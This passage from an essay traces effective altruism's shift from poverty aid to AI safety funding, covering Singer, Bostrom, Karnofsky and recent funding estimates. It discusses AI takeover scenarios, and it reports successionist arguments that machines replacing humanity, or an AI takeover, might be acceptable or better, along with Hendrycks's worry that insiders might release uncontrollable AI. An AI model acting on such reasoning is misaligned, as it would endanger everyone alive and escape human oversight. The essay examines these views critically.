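The philosopher Alice Crary thinks it is a mistake to compare causes in this way at all. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she argues that effective altruists try to measure well-being from a detached standpoint, the "point of view of the universe", a phrase Singer and de Lazari-Radek used as the title of their book. From this standpoint, they can compare the interests of people in distant countries, farm animals and people who might live millions of years from now. Crary therefore thinks the turn to AI exposes a flaw that effective altruism had from the start, and that Singer's proposal to choose means that also help people now does not fix it.

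Crary's main complaint is that this standpoint hides injustice. To understand what anti-racist and Indigenous movements are protesting, one has to know the history of a particular group and how institutions keep harming it. Effective altruists tend to assess single interventions, such as a medicine, by their effect on well-being, and she thinks this leads them to neglect the causes of poverty. She also objects that MacAskill and Ord treat climate change, which is already killing people and driving them from their homes, as less urgent than AI because it is less likely to end humanity.

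The drowning-child example is open to a similar criticism. Akova quotes the philosopher Scott Wisor, who points out that only one person at the pond can make choices. Poor people make difficult decisions every day, and Wisor thinks they might reasonably resent being compared to helpless children. Akova responds by adding that the extremely poor have a right to help, so donors are repaying a debt as well as using their ability to do good.

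Some effective altruists reply to criticism like Crary's by saying that their method allows them to fund social movements and use evidence from history and sociology. Crary answers that they can't understand injustice properly while they are committed to a detached standpoint. This seems too strong, because an impartial donor can study a country's history and conclude that a campaign for land reform would help its people more than bed nets would. Akova examines research on debt, war, colonialism and other causes of poverty, and concludes that the demand for systemic change is partly justified but does not undermine effective altruism.

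Crary's objection weakens the premise that we should do the most good more than it weakens the rescue principle. Someone who pulls a child from a pond doesn't need to add up well-being across the universe. Singer's claim about distance is impartial, but it doesn't require anyone to weigh a stranger in Bengal against 100 trillion possible people. A donor could therefore agree with Crary and still accept a duty to rescue. Crary would prefer that the donor support movements for social change, but a donor with only $5,000 would still have to choose among them.

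## Would it matter if AI replaced humanity?

A large enough asteroid would end intelligent life on Earth, but an AI that killed all humans might go on existing afterwards. If it had a good life, or built other machines that did, there would still be someone to enjoy the next billion years. Donors who fund AI safety to prevent extinction usually assume that the two disasters would do the same kind of damage.

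Whether this would make extinction less bad depends on why one thinks it is bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as we might distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or die early. Torres thinks that nothing else about extinction is bad, and on that view it makes no difference whether happy machines outlive us. People who think that being extinct would be a further loss have to say what we would lose, and whether machines could make up for it:

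| What extinction would destroy | Could happy, conscious machines make up for it? |
|---|---|
| The rest of the lives of people alive now | No |
| The well-being of later generations | Yes, if the machines had as much |
| Future science and art | Yes, if the machines' work were as valuable |
| Perhaps the only beings in the universe who can choose between right and wrong | Yes, if the machines could choose too |
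| Humanity, as something valuable in itself | No, unless the machines count as part of humanity |

People who agree about the asteroid can therefore disagree about AI. Some of them also mean different things by "humanity", which can refer to our species alone or include whatever descendants we may have. Torres notes that some people who seem to be defending humanity's survival in fact favour the extinction of our species. They want a galaxy full of flourishing minds, which don't have to be human.

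### Singer on replacement

Singer (2015) argues in *The Most Good You Can Do* that the evolution of superior intelligence in humans was bad for chimpanzees but good for us. He thinks it debatable whether it was good overall, but says it may turn out to have been if human life is good enough to offset the suffering we have inflicted on animals and if life keeps getting better for both. He points out that existential risk, as Bostrom defines it, concerns the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life", not of human beings. In Singer's view, the replacement of our species by another form of conscious intelligent life is "not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". He thinks the main question about advanced AI is whether it will promote well-being for all sentient beings, including itself, rather than whether it will be friendly to us.

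This follows from valuing well-being impartially:

1. Well-being is equally valuable whether a human, an animal or a machine has it.
2. Extinction would be bad mainly because future generations would have had so much well-being.
3. Conscious machines could have at least as much.
4. Therefore, if such machines replaced us, most of what makes extinction bad would not happen.

Singer has defended something like step 1 for most of his career. According to Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas*, his 1975 book *Animal Liberation* popularised the word "speciesism", which the animal rights advocate Richard Ryder had coined. Step 2 is the central claim of the 2013 essay, though in 2015 Singer attributed it to Parfit and Bostrom. He wrote that even if the machines killed everyone alive, those deaths would be a very small part of the loss Parfit and Bostrom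 had in mind.

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Singer about a case from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Aliens come to Earth and may do away with us, and we have reason to believe they would be happier here than we are. Cowen said he knew no utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer replied. He was assuming that the aliens were wiser than us, gave full weight to human interests and had correctly worked out that a better world required getting rid of us. Cowen then asked him to suppose only that the aliens were happier. Singer, who claimed no particular loyalty to his own species, still sided with them because their interests would coincide with the general good.

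But Singer doesn't think that happiness elsewhere makes our extinction any less bad. When Cowen asked about intelligent aliens too far away ever to reach us, Singer answered that the loss would be just the same. Those aliens would be happy whether or not we survived. Likewise, if machines would be just as happy living alongside us, killing everyone gains nothing and loses all the well-being that people would have had. So the argument for replacement works only if humans would get in the machines' way or use resources that the machines could use better.

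### How much of the case for AI safety remains?

Suppose that 100 trillion people would live if we survived, and that machines replacing us would have exactly as much well-being as those people. The only loss would then be the deaths of the 8.2 billion people alive today, less than 0.01 per cent of the loss if an asteroid wiped us out. If the machines had just 0.01 per cent more well-being than the future people, the gain would be worth 10 billion lives, more than the number killed, so on the total view killing everyone would be an improvement.

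Hardly anyone can be confident that the machines would do so well, though. If someone puts the chance at 10 per cent, and otherwise expects the machines to have no well-being, the expected loss from extinction by AI is still 90 trillion future lives. Even at 90 per cent, the expected loss is 10 trillion lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive. The chance of happy successors therefore makes preventing extinction by AI less valuable than preventing an equally likely extinction by asteroid, but the value may still be enormous for anyone who counts future lives. The case based on present people doesn't change, because it never included anyone who comes after us.

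Singer's standard, promoting the well-being of all sentient beings, may matter more for what AI safety work should try to achieve. Engineers could build an AI that reliably obeys people, and people could use it to run cheaper factory farms. We would be safe from such an AI, but it would not meet Singer's standard.

### Worthy successors

Some people in the AI industry welcome replacement. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that we should not resist succession. Page uses Singer's vocabulary, but he also describes superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution, which is a different argument from Singer's. Greater intelligence might help machines outcompete us without making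 them happy, and Singer would see nothing good in a more intelligent universe where nobody enjoyed anything.

In June 2025 Singer was the tenth guest on *Worthy Successor*, a series of interviews about which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. The host, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella (2025), titled the episode *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*. A machine could meet the standard of joy as well as a person could, so the title fits what Singer had written ten years earlier.

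Faggella's proposal goes further than Singer's 2015 passage. In a report on one of his symposiums, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, he defines the "moral aim" of advanced AI as creating an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Singer claimed only that replacement need not be a catastrophe, which someone can accept without thinking that anybody should try to bring it about. Not everyone at such events shares Faggella's aim. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, telling a "Worthy Successor" symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

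### Hendrycks's objection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks impartial reasoning about well-being becomes dangerous when the people who build AI accept it. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he worries more about utilitarians than about "accelerationists" such as Sutton, who think greater intelligence should win out. He argues that utilitarians are more numerous among the industry's leaders and sound kinder.

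Hendrycks grants that perhaps no utilitarian at an AI company would endorse human extinction. He expects that many would prefer something like Bostrom's idea of reserving a small part of the future for humans. But he worries about what they would do if they had to choose between a guarantee of human survival and the chance of an immense number of blissful machines. In his example, the public votes to limit the power of AI and keep people in charge. Utilitarians who thought this would deprive the machines of too much well-being might release AI systems able to take control, and accept some risk that humanity would die out.

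Hendrycks's evidence that people think this way is mixed. Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher he cites, estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior to us, and another 5 per cent because it will be fitter to survive. These figures are one person's estimates. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, but this doesn't show how many do. Hendrycks also lists marriages, a shared house and past jobs that connect effective altruists with Anthropic and other AI companies. These ties make it likely that utilitarian ideas circulate at the companies, but they are weak evidence of what anyone would do in the case he imagines.

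Two of the writers he quotes come closer to his point. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", because they are more likely than we are to answer important moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing an AI takeover with a single person ruling the world, not with democracy.

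Hendrycks wants the government to eventually block utilitarian influence on AI development. He instead recommends Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected with them. Under Eigenism, parents may care much more about their own child than about a stranger, and people may put humanity before machines. But the same weighting would let us put a neighbour's child before a child in Bengal. Singer rejected that preference in his 1972 essay, so anyone who adopts Eigenism to protect humanity from replacement also weakens the duty to give to the distant poor.

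One can favour humanity without adopting a general theory of connection. *Why I am not a successionist* states a preference for a future in which our actual descendants slowly spread over the planets, even if an AI successor would produce more well-being. Singer would probably regard this as a prejudice in favour of one's own group. Most people share the preference, but that doesn't show it is justified, since most people have also thought it obvious that their own nation or race mattered more than others.

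Part of Hendrycks's case is compatible with impartiality. He says that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future on a theory that most people reject. A utilitarian can agree, since anyone whose calculation favours risking everyone's life may well have made a mistake. Singer made a similar point about Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and utilitarian who was then facing fraud charges. He told Cowen that Bankman-Fried had been too confident of his own judgement, and that people who can't be sure of the outcome should sometimes follow rules of thumb.

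### Would the machines have good lives?

Singer's claim applies only to conscious successors, and nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious. In 2023 he agreed with Cowen that the large language models of the time were not sentient. If the machines that replaced us felt nothing, on Singer's view extinction by AI would be as bad as extinction by asteroid, however much the machines built or discovered.

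In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, Mogensen argued that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. If so, machines without any experience might still matter morally, and conscious ones might not. Mogensen also took seriously several arguments that human extinction could be desirable, but concluded that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

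Conscious machines could also be miserable. In *Are we prepared for AI to become conscious?* (2025), Singer says that if we created beings more like non-human animals, we ought to treat them much better than we treat animals now. Some longtermists think the Milky Way could support 10^45 digital people per century, which makes mistakes more serious. If these people's lives were bad, replacing humanity with them would be far worse than leaving the galaxy empty.

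An AI that kills everyone is a particularly unpromising successor. Torres, who is sceptical that this will happen, describes the standard scenario, in which a superintelligent AI kills us all and uses the atoms in our bodies to pursue whatever goals it has. MacAskill similarly told Singer and de Lazari-Radek on their podcast that if we lose control, the system in charge could have "quite alien preferences" (Singer published extracts as *New podcast release Will MacAskill*). A machine with arbitrary goals has no particular reason to make anyone happy, itself included. So even people who would welcome happy successors need AI safety research to work out how to give a machine the right goals.

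They also have a reason to wait. If intelligent life could last another billion years, spending a century finding out whether machines can be happy would take only a ten-millionth of that time, whereas nobody could reverse human extinction. This argument is harder to use against Hendrycks's imagined vote, because people might decide to keep AI under control for ever.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, suggest a more limited use for a successor. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our extinction. But if a virus or climate change brought us close to extinction, it might be useful to have a successor that could preserve this value and pass it on. This plan would help much less if the threat were AI, since an AI that had destroyed humanity could also destroy the successor or take over its computers.

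### The people who would die

Someone who leaves a child to drown can't excuse himself by saying that a happier child will be born tomorrow. The new child may be just as valuable, but the first still loses her life. An AI that killed everyone would take the lives of 8.2 billion people, and happiness among machines wouldn't bring any of them back. Anyone who accepts the rescue principle for the child's sake has the same reason to prevent these deaths, whether or not intelligent life continues.

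Singer's principle, however, can excuse someone from a rescue that would keep them from promoting a comparable good. Someone convinced that saving humanity would prevent trillions of blissful machine lives could claim that the principle doesn't require them to save humanity. The principle wouldn't permit them to kill anyone, but it would no longer require them to stop the killing.

Two common moral views would rule out sacrificing humanity for machines that would do better. On the prior existence view, machines that will exist only if we build them don't count. Many non-utilitarians also believe that we may not let billions of people die for the sake of beings who might otherwise never exist. Singer rejected the prior existence view in 2011, and as a utilitarian he can treat a ban on such sacrifices only as a rule of thumb. His case for protecting the people alive today therefore depends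 heavily on how uncertain we are that the machines would do better.

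## Why did early effective altruists turn to AI?

Ten years before Beckstead, Singer and Wage published their essay, Nick Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should put preventing extinction ahead of almost everything else. People pressed this argument on Holden Karnofsky soon after he helped start GiveWell in 2007, but he kept recommending charities that fight disease and poverty. He accepted much of the philosophy years before he supported any work on AI, so the philosophy alone can't explain why he began supporting it.

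### Bostrom's two papers

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that for a utilitarian, safety matters far more than speed in developing the technology to settle space. The stars are burning energy that could support vast numbers of happy people, so delay wastes some of it. But the stars will last for billions of years, so settling space ten million years late would lose less than 1 per cent of what we could have had, while dying out first would lose all of it. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. On the person-affecting view, speed matters too, because people alive today gain nothing from technology that arrives after they die.

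His second paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), includes the calculation behind his figure of 10^16 future lives, which assumes that nobody ever leaves the Earth. Bostrom supposed that the planet stays habitable for another billion years, which is ten million centuries, and that it can support at least a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, then the future could hold:

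1 billion people × 10 million centuries = 10^16 lives

One millionth of one percentage point is one in 100 million, so a reduction in risk of that size is worth:

10^16 × 1/100,000,000 = 100 million lives

Thorstad starts from this calculation in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Nearly all of the result comes from future people. Among the 8.2 billion people alive today, the same reduction would save 82 lives in expectation.

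Bostrom's reasoning applies to existential risk in general. A telescope that finds asteroids would be worth as much as AI research if it lowered the risk by the same amount. Someone who agreed with him still had to decide which risks were large and whether anyone could reduce them.

### Oxford and the Singularity Institute

In Oxford, people working on extinction and people working on poverty were often colleagues. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. Ord, of Giving What We Can, worked at the institute, and Beckstead joined it after his doctorate. The Centre for Effective Altruism later shared an office with it.

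The American connection began with the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, Karnofsky describes several of its supporters, whom he and Elie Hassenfeld met in 2007. They talked mostly about rationality, and he didn't think of altruism as central to their community. Around 2010, as some people who cared about charity were hearing about AI, some members of this community became interested in charity. Less Wrong, the website where many of them wrote, published an article in favour of giving generously and effectively and held a contest for the best essay on efficient charity.

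In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010), Karnofsky called it a shame that many people laughed off the risks of AI, but he did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Beckstead was the first to comment, and another reader asked whether anyone who valued total utility could prefer a charity that helps people alive today to one that reduces existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky agreed with the point "if taken literally", and added that he definitely valued future generations. But he thought this was far from a reason to give to any existing charity, because he had heard no proposal that he expected to make a real difference to human survival.

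Beckstead replied that nobody compares voting to Pascal's mugging, though a voter in an American swing state may have only one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would save 70 million of the people then alive, in expectation, and he thought this more important than a good election result. An effort with one chance in 10 million of achieving that reduction would lower the risk by one in a billion, in expectation, and he believed that a lifetime of effective donations could do as much. That would save about seven of the people then alive. A donor could save as many with bed nets for about $40,000 at today's prices, so by Beckstead's figure, extinction charities do more good than aid only if future people count.

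Karnofsky answered that small probabilities didn't bother him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he trusted the figure. But he had no idea what probability to give the Singularity Institute's plans, beyond a sense that they were very unlikely to work. On this point, the two men disagreed much more about evidence than about ethics.

### The critique of 2012

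GiveWell's supporters kept asking about the Singularity Institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) explained on Less Wrong why GiveWell would not recommend it. The Institute believed that somebody might build an AI far smarter than people within 20 to 100 years. It thought such an AI would reshape the world to suit its goals, and would more or less wipe us out unless its designers took great care to make those goals "Friendly". The Institute wanted to work out a theory of Friendliness before anyone built such an AI.

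Karnofsky objected that the theory would not make such an AI safe. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's best experts had checked the theory, because the designers would be relying entirely on reasoning that nobody had been able to test. He also thought the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to follow it. An agent, by contrast, works out the best action and then carries it out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, and thought the Institute was encouraging people to build agents. Finally, he found the Institute's scenario too specific, because better AI tools might come first and change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless.

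He also criticised the organisation for having few impressive achievements or endorsements, and for losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Supporters often told him that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging and pointed out that the Institute's leading figures rejected it too.

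Karnofsky still called reducing global catastrophic risks, particularly those that might cause extinction, "a relatively high-potential cause", and suggested that committed donors put money aside until better organisations appeared. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, read a draft and agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or not yet clearly answered. According to the Alignment Forum page *Holden Karnofsky*, the post became the most upvoted article ever on Less Wrong.

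### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and had become an advocate of funding work on AI risk. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, called this change a major factor in the foundation's decision to take up the subject. The main differences in his thinking were these:

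| Question | His view around 2012 | His view in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Why do so few experts worry about AI? | They probably have good arguments that they haven't bothered to publish | No existing field has the relevant expertise |
| Will advanced AI be a tool? | Probably | Perhaps, but the risk that it won't be is greater than he had thought |
| Do the people who worry about AI rely on tiny probabilities? | Many supporters do | Key researchers mostly don't |
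| Can a project succeed without regular feedback on its results? | Very rarely | Often enough to be worth trying |

Karnofsky's change of mind about experts' silence mattered most. In 2012 he assumed that any important subject would have experts, and that their silence about the Institute's ideas meant they had strong objections. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in these ideas or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular argument against them.

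In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found it similar to what the Institute had been arguing for years, only clearer. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it attracted admirers, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed that making an AI's goals match human values was a problem. The critics Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and none of the AI researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, organised by the Future of Life Institute, convinced him that he had been wrong about the hidden counterarguments.

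Advances in machine learning also weakened Karnofsky's confidence in tools. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and he came to think that this might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. He had also hoped that people would be able to inspect an AI's reasoning, but deep learning made that look extremely hard. These were guesses he made in 2016. In its letter of March 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that AI systems had begun to do significant chunks of engineering work themselves, which shows that agents now exist but not how dangerous they are.

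Karnofsky's reasons are good reasons to take the subject seriously, but they show less than they might seem to. If experts have no good rebuttal to an argument because they have never thought about it, their silence is not evidence for or against it. Russell's agreement was stronger evidence, but he was only one researcher, and Karnofsky didn't read the open letter that followed the conference as an endorsement of Bostrom's book.

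Karnofsky's friends may also have influenced him. By 2016 he shared a house with Beckstead, who had come to work for Open Philanthropy, and he had been particularly impressed by Carl Shulman, one of the people he first met in 2007. In his memoir for Open Philanthropy, he calls his changing social circle a real but relatively minor factor. He may be right, though people are poor judges of how much their friends have influenced them.

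### The first grants

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy named AI as a priority within its work on global catastrophic risks. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants. Open Philanthropy decided that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals, so it added $1,186,000. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates this award to August 2015. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, advised Open Philanthropy on the applications. One of the 37 successful projects was at MIRI, which Karnofsky had advised donors not to support.

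The foundation acknowledged that the research might be of no use to AI safety, and that nobody could yet tell which directions would matter. But it valued the chance to bring mainstream academics into a field that barely existed. A GiveWell recommendation in 2012 would have needed far better evidence. Karnofsky had since studied the history of philanthropy and found many donors who seemed to have achieved a great deal through good reasoning, without the steady feedback that a bed-net programme provides. He knew that successes are easier to find in the records than failures, but thought there were enough successes to justify trying the same approach.

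In May 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the foundation would make a bigger bet on AI that year than on any of its other causes, though not necessarily in money. A year later Daniel Dewey, the officer in charge of AI, reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that the subject was taking up a lot of the senior staff's time.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

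Karnofsky justified the bet by three criteria that effective altruists use to compare causes. Scale (or importance) is how much good it would do to solve a problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort people already make. Effective altruists sometimes write the criteria as factors that multiply to give the good done per dollar:

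| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Scale | Good done per percentage of the problem solved |
| Tractability | Percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in resources per extra dollar |

Suppose two problems are equally large and equally tractable, but one receives $5 billion a year and the other $5 million. Another $1 million increases spending on the first by 0.02 per cent and on the second by 20 per cent. By this method, a dollar does a thousand times as much good when spent on the second. The method therefore strongly favoured AI safety, which hardly anyone was funding.

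The advantage is partly an artefact of measuring new spending as a percentage of existing spending. As spending on a problem approaches zero, the percentage increase from one more dollar grows without limit, but the first dollar doesn't do infinite good, and it may do none if nobody knows how to spend it. Alexander Berger recalls in his letter for Coefficient Giving that the foundation was short of talented people and had no clear strategy in its early years of funding AI.

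Neglectedness can't explain the timing, either, because AI safety was even more neglected in 2012, when Karnofsky turned it down, than in 2015. After Musk's gift, he worried that the field was no longer neglected, since whatever had convinced him might have convinced other donors too. But his estimates of the problem's scale and tractability had risen, and during 2015 he also came to expect powerful AI sooner.

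80,000 Hours used the same three criteria to choose careers. In an article that the EA Forum attributes to Benjamin Todd and dates to October 2017, it ranked safeguarding civilisation as the world's biggest priority. It said the analysis drew heavily on Bostrom's 2013 paper and unpublished work by Ord. It started with a 3 per cent chance of extinction within a century. In a population of 10 billion, that is 300 million expected deaths, probably more than the diseases of poverty would cause over the same period. It then argued that future generations made the stakes millions of times higher.

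For AI, the article relied on a survey of 350 researchers. They gave a 75 per cent chance that machines would do every task better than people by the end of the century, and a 5 per cent chance that the result would be extremely bad. Multiplying the two gives about a 4 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. These were guesses about a technology that did not exist in 2017, and the article noted that the answers varied with the wording of the questions. Still, 80,000 Hours was now telling readers that the best career might be working to prevent extinction.

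### Two critics in 2015

Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who admired the movement's work on poverty, left an effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters in the summer of 2015 worried. He had heard a lot about AI and much less than he had hoped about the poor. He found it suspicious that a movement full of computer scientists had decided that funding computer science was the best way to help the world.

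Matthews also attacked the arithmetic. Bostrom had estimated that if people settled space and ran minds on computers, the future could hold at least 10^52 lives. A $1,000 gift that lowered the risk of extinction by one in 10^17 would then be the best donation anyone had ever made. If that denominator had a few dozen more zeros, the gift would be worthless, and Matthews didn't see how anyone could tell the two cases apart. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that each extra zero requires more knowledge to justify, and that anyone who gives a gift less than one chance in 10^60 of helping must be surer of that than people are of almost anything.

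An observation Karnofsky made in 2016 also answers Matthews. He found that the leading staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did not argue from minute probabilities, and expected to show that their main scenarios had a chance of at least 1 per cent, or even 10. That is a fair defence of worrying about AI but a weaker defence of the donation, because a donor who knows that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent still doesn't know how far $1,000 would reduce it.

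The philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* in the London Review of Books in September 2015, under the title "Stop the Robot Apocalypse". Her main complaint was that effective altruists ask what one more person or dollar can achieve, and so take for granted the institutions that keep people poor. She asked what the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would be, and doubted that anyone could calculate the value of a wholly different society.

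McMahan replied in 2016 that an individual donor has to decide what to do given what states and other people will actually do. Singer had answered the £5 argument similarly in 1972. This reply explains why a donor might buy nets instead of waiting for a revolution, but it doesn't answer Srinivasan's question about numbers. If effective altruists could guess the odds that a research grant would help prevent an AI catastrophe, they could also have guessed the odds for a political movement. Their choice of which speculative projects to investigate depended partly on the people they knew and the subjects they understood, much as Matthews suspected.

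The shift continued despite both critics. Open Philanthropy began making grants for AI safety in 2015. In 2017 MacAskill and Ord began to use the word "longtermism" for the outlook behind the shift, which people had usually described as an interest in existential risk or the far future.

### Did the 2013 essay make a difference?

There is little evidence that *Preventing human extinction* influenced any of this. Karnofsky doesn't mention it when he explains how he changed his mind about AI and about effective altruists. He mentions Singer only to say that his description of the community, which is about the people he met through Yudkowsky's circle, would not fit Singer, and to link to Singer's TED talk as a sign that the name "effective altruism" was catching on. 80,000 Hours credited Bostrom and Ord, and in 2015 Singer attributed the argument to Parfit and Bostrom.

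The essay also can't have given Karnofsky its main premise, since he had already said in 2010 that he valued future generations. He lacked a reason to think that work on AI would help, and Beckstead, Singer and Wage didn't discuss AI. Beckstead himself probably had much more influence than the essay. He had argued with Karnofsky about extinction three years before the essay appeared, and by 2016 he was in charge of Open Philanthropy's grants to the effective altruism community.

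The essay could have mattered more to people who had come to the movement through the drowning child argument and trusted Singer. His name on an argument about extinction may have made the subject respectable to them. This is plausible, but showing it would require testimony from such readers, and the accounts from Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours come from people who were already in touch with Bostrom's circle.

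## How much money and effort has moved from aid to AI safety?

In 2025 effective altruist donors and foundations gave roughly $600 million to reduce global catastrophic risks, about two and a half times as much as in 2024. Funders use this category for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and similar threats. They also gave about $1 billion to global health, more than the year before. AI safety's share of the movement's money has grown a lot since 2012, mainly because total giving has grown rather than because donors stopped funding aid such as bed nets.

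### The record since 2012

Nobody has published a continuous yearly series of what the movement spends on each cause. The table puts together the best figures from GiveWell's annual reports, the funders' own announcements and, for 2024 and 2025, an estimate that covers most of the movement:

| Year | Directed by GiveWell | Catastrophic risk, all funders | Known grants that include AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
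| 2012 | About $10 million | No estimate | None that GiveWell recommended |
| 2015 | About $110 million | No estimate | $1.2 million, Open Philanthropy's first |
| 2017 | About $120 million | No estimate | $30 million over three years, from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI |
| 2021 | Over $500 million | No estimate | No reliable total |
| 2022 | About $440 million | No estimate | Part of the FTX Future Fund's $132 million |
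| 2024 | $397 million | About $240 million | $46 million, Open Philanthropy's technical research grants |
| 2025 | $427 million | About $600 million | $157 million, Coefficient Giving's technical research grants |
| 2026 | About $1 billion expected | No estimate yet | No total yet |

The last column lists examples, so it can't show a trend except between 2024 and 2025, where both figures cover the same programme. GiveWell has also changed how it counts the money it directs. Even so, it directed more than forty times as much in 2025 as in 2012, which suggests that AI safety hasn't simply replaced aid. The growth wasn't steady, since GiveWell directed less in 2024 than in 2021.

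In 2025 Jacco, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to track the movement's grants year by year using public databases. He first concluded that they had been falling since 2022, and that AI and other long-term priorities were now crowding out global health. But his records for 2025 covered only part of the year. He had estimated GiveWell's total by doubling its grants up to June, and a reader pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more than that. Another found that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its spending on catastrophic risks that year. Jacco added the missing money and withdrew his conclusion that funding was falling.

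The older figures in his spreadsheet are more reliable. A reader compared 2022 with 2024 and found that grants for global health had fallen by 9 per cent and grants for long-term and existential risks by 13 per cent.

### The FTX Future Fund

The fall after 2022 came partly because the movement lost a very large donor, Bankman-Fried. He had made a fortune from FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to give most of it away. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), a hostile account, traces this plan to a lunch in 2012 at which MacAskill recommended earning to give.

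In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it, and MacAskill advised it. The fund aimed to spend at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments. AI was one of its priorities, along with pandemics, forecasting and the effective altruism community.

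In November FTX couldn't pay customers who tried to withdraw their money. Beckstead and his colleagues resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's creditors. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years in prison for fraud.

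The $132 million is therefore the amount promised, and only some of it paid for work. It is also weak evidence of a shift away from aid, because the fund's money came from a new donor. When the fund collapsed, people working on long-term causes lost the most.

### The jump in 2025

The best estimate for recent years comes from Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. Moore coordinates a network of more than 70 giving organisations for Giving What We Can. He puts the money they moved at about $1.2 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. About 20 per cent went to catastrophic risks in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025, which gives:

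2024: $1.2 billion × 20% ≈ $240 million

2025: $2 billion × 30% ≈ $600 million

Moore seems to round his shares to the nearest 5 or 10 points. If the true shares were anywhere from 15 to 25 per cent in 2024 and from 25 to 35 per cent in 2025, spending on catastrophic risks in 2025 was between about 1.7 and almost 4 times its 2024 level. The estimate of two and a half times is near the middle of that range.

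Moore also gives shares for the network without Coefficient Giving, so one can work out roughly where the increase came from:

| Funder | Total in 2024 | Catastrophic risk in 2024 | Total in 2025 | Catastrophic risk in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $650 million | $130 million | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Everyone else | $550 million | $110 million | $980 million | $100 million |
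| All | $1.2 billion | $240 million | $2 billion | $600 million |

On these figures, the whole increase came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Other donors gave about $100 million to work on catastrophic risks in each year, and this fell from 20 to 10 per cent of their giving only because they gave much more to other causes. They put about 70 per cent of their money into global health.

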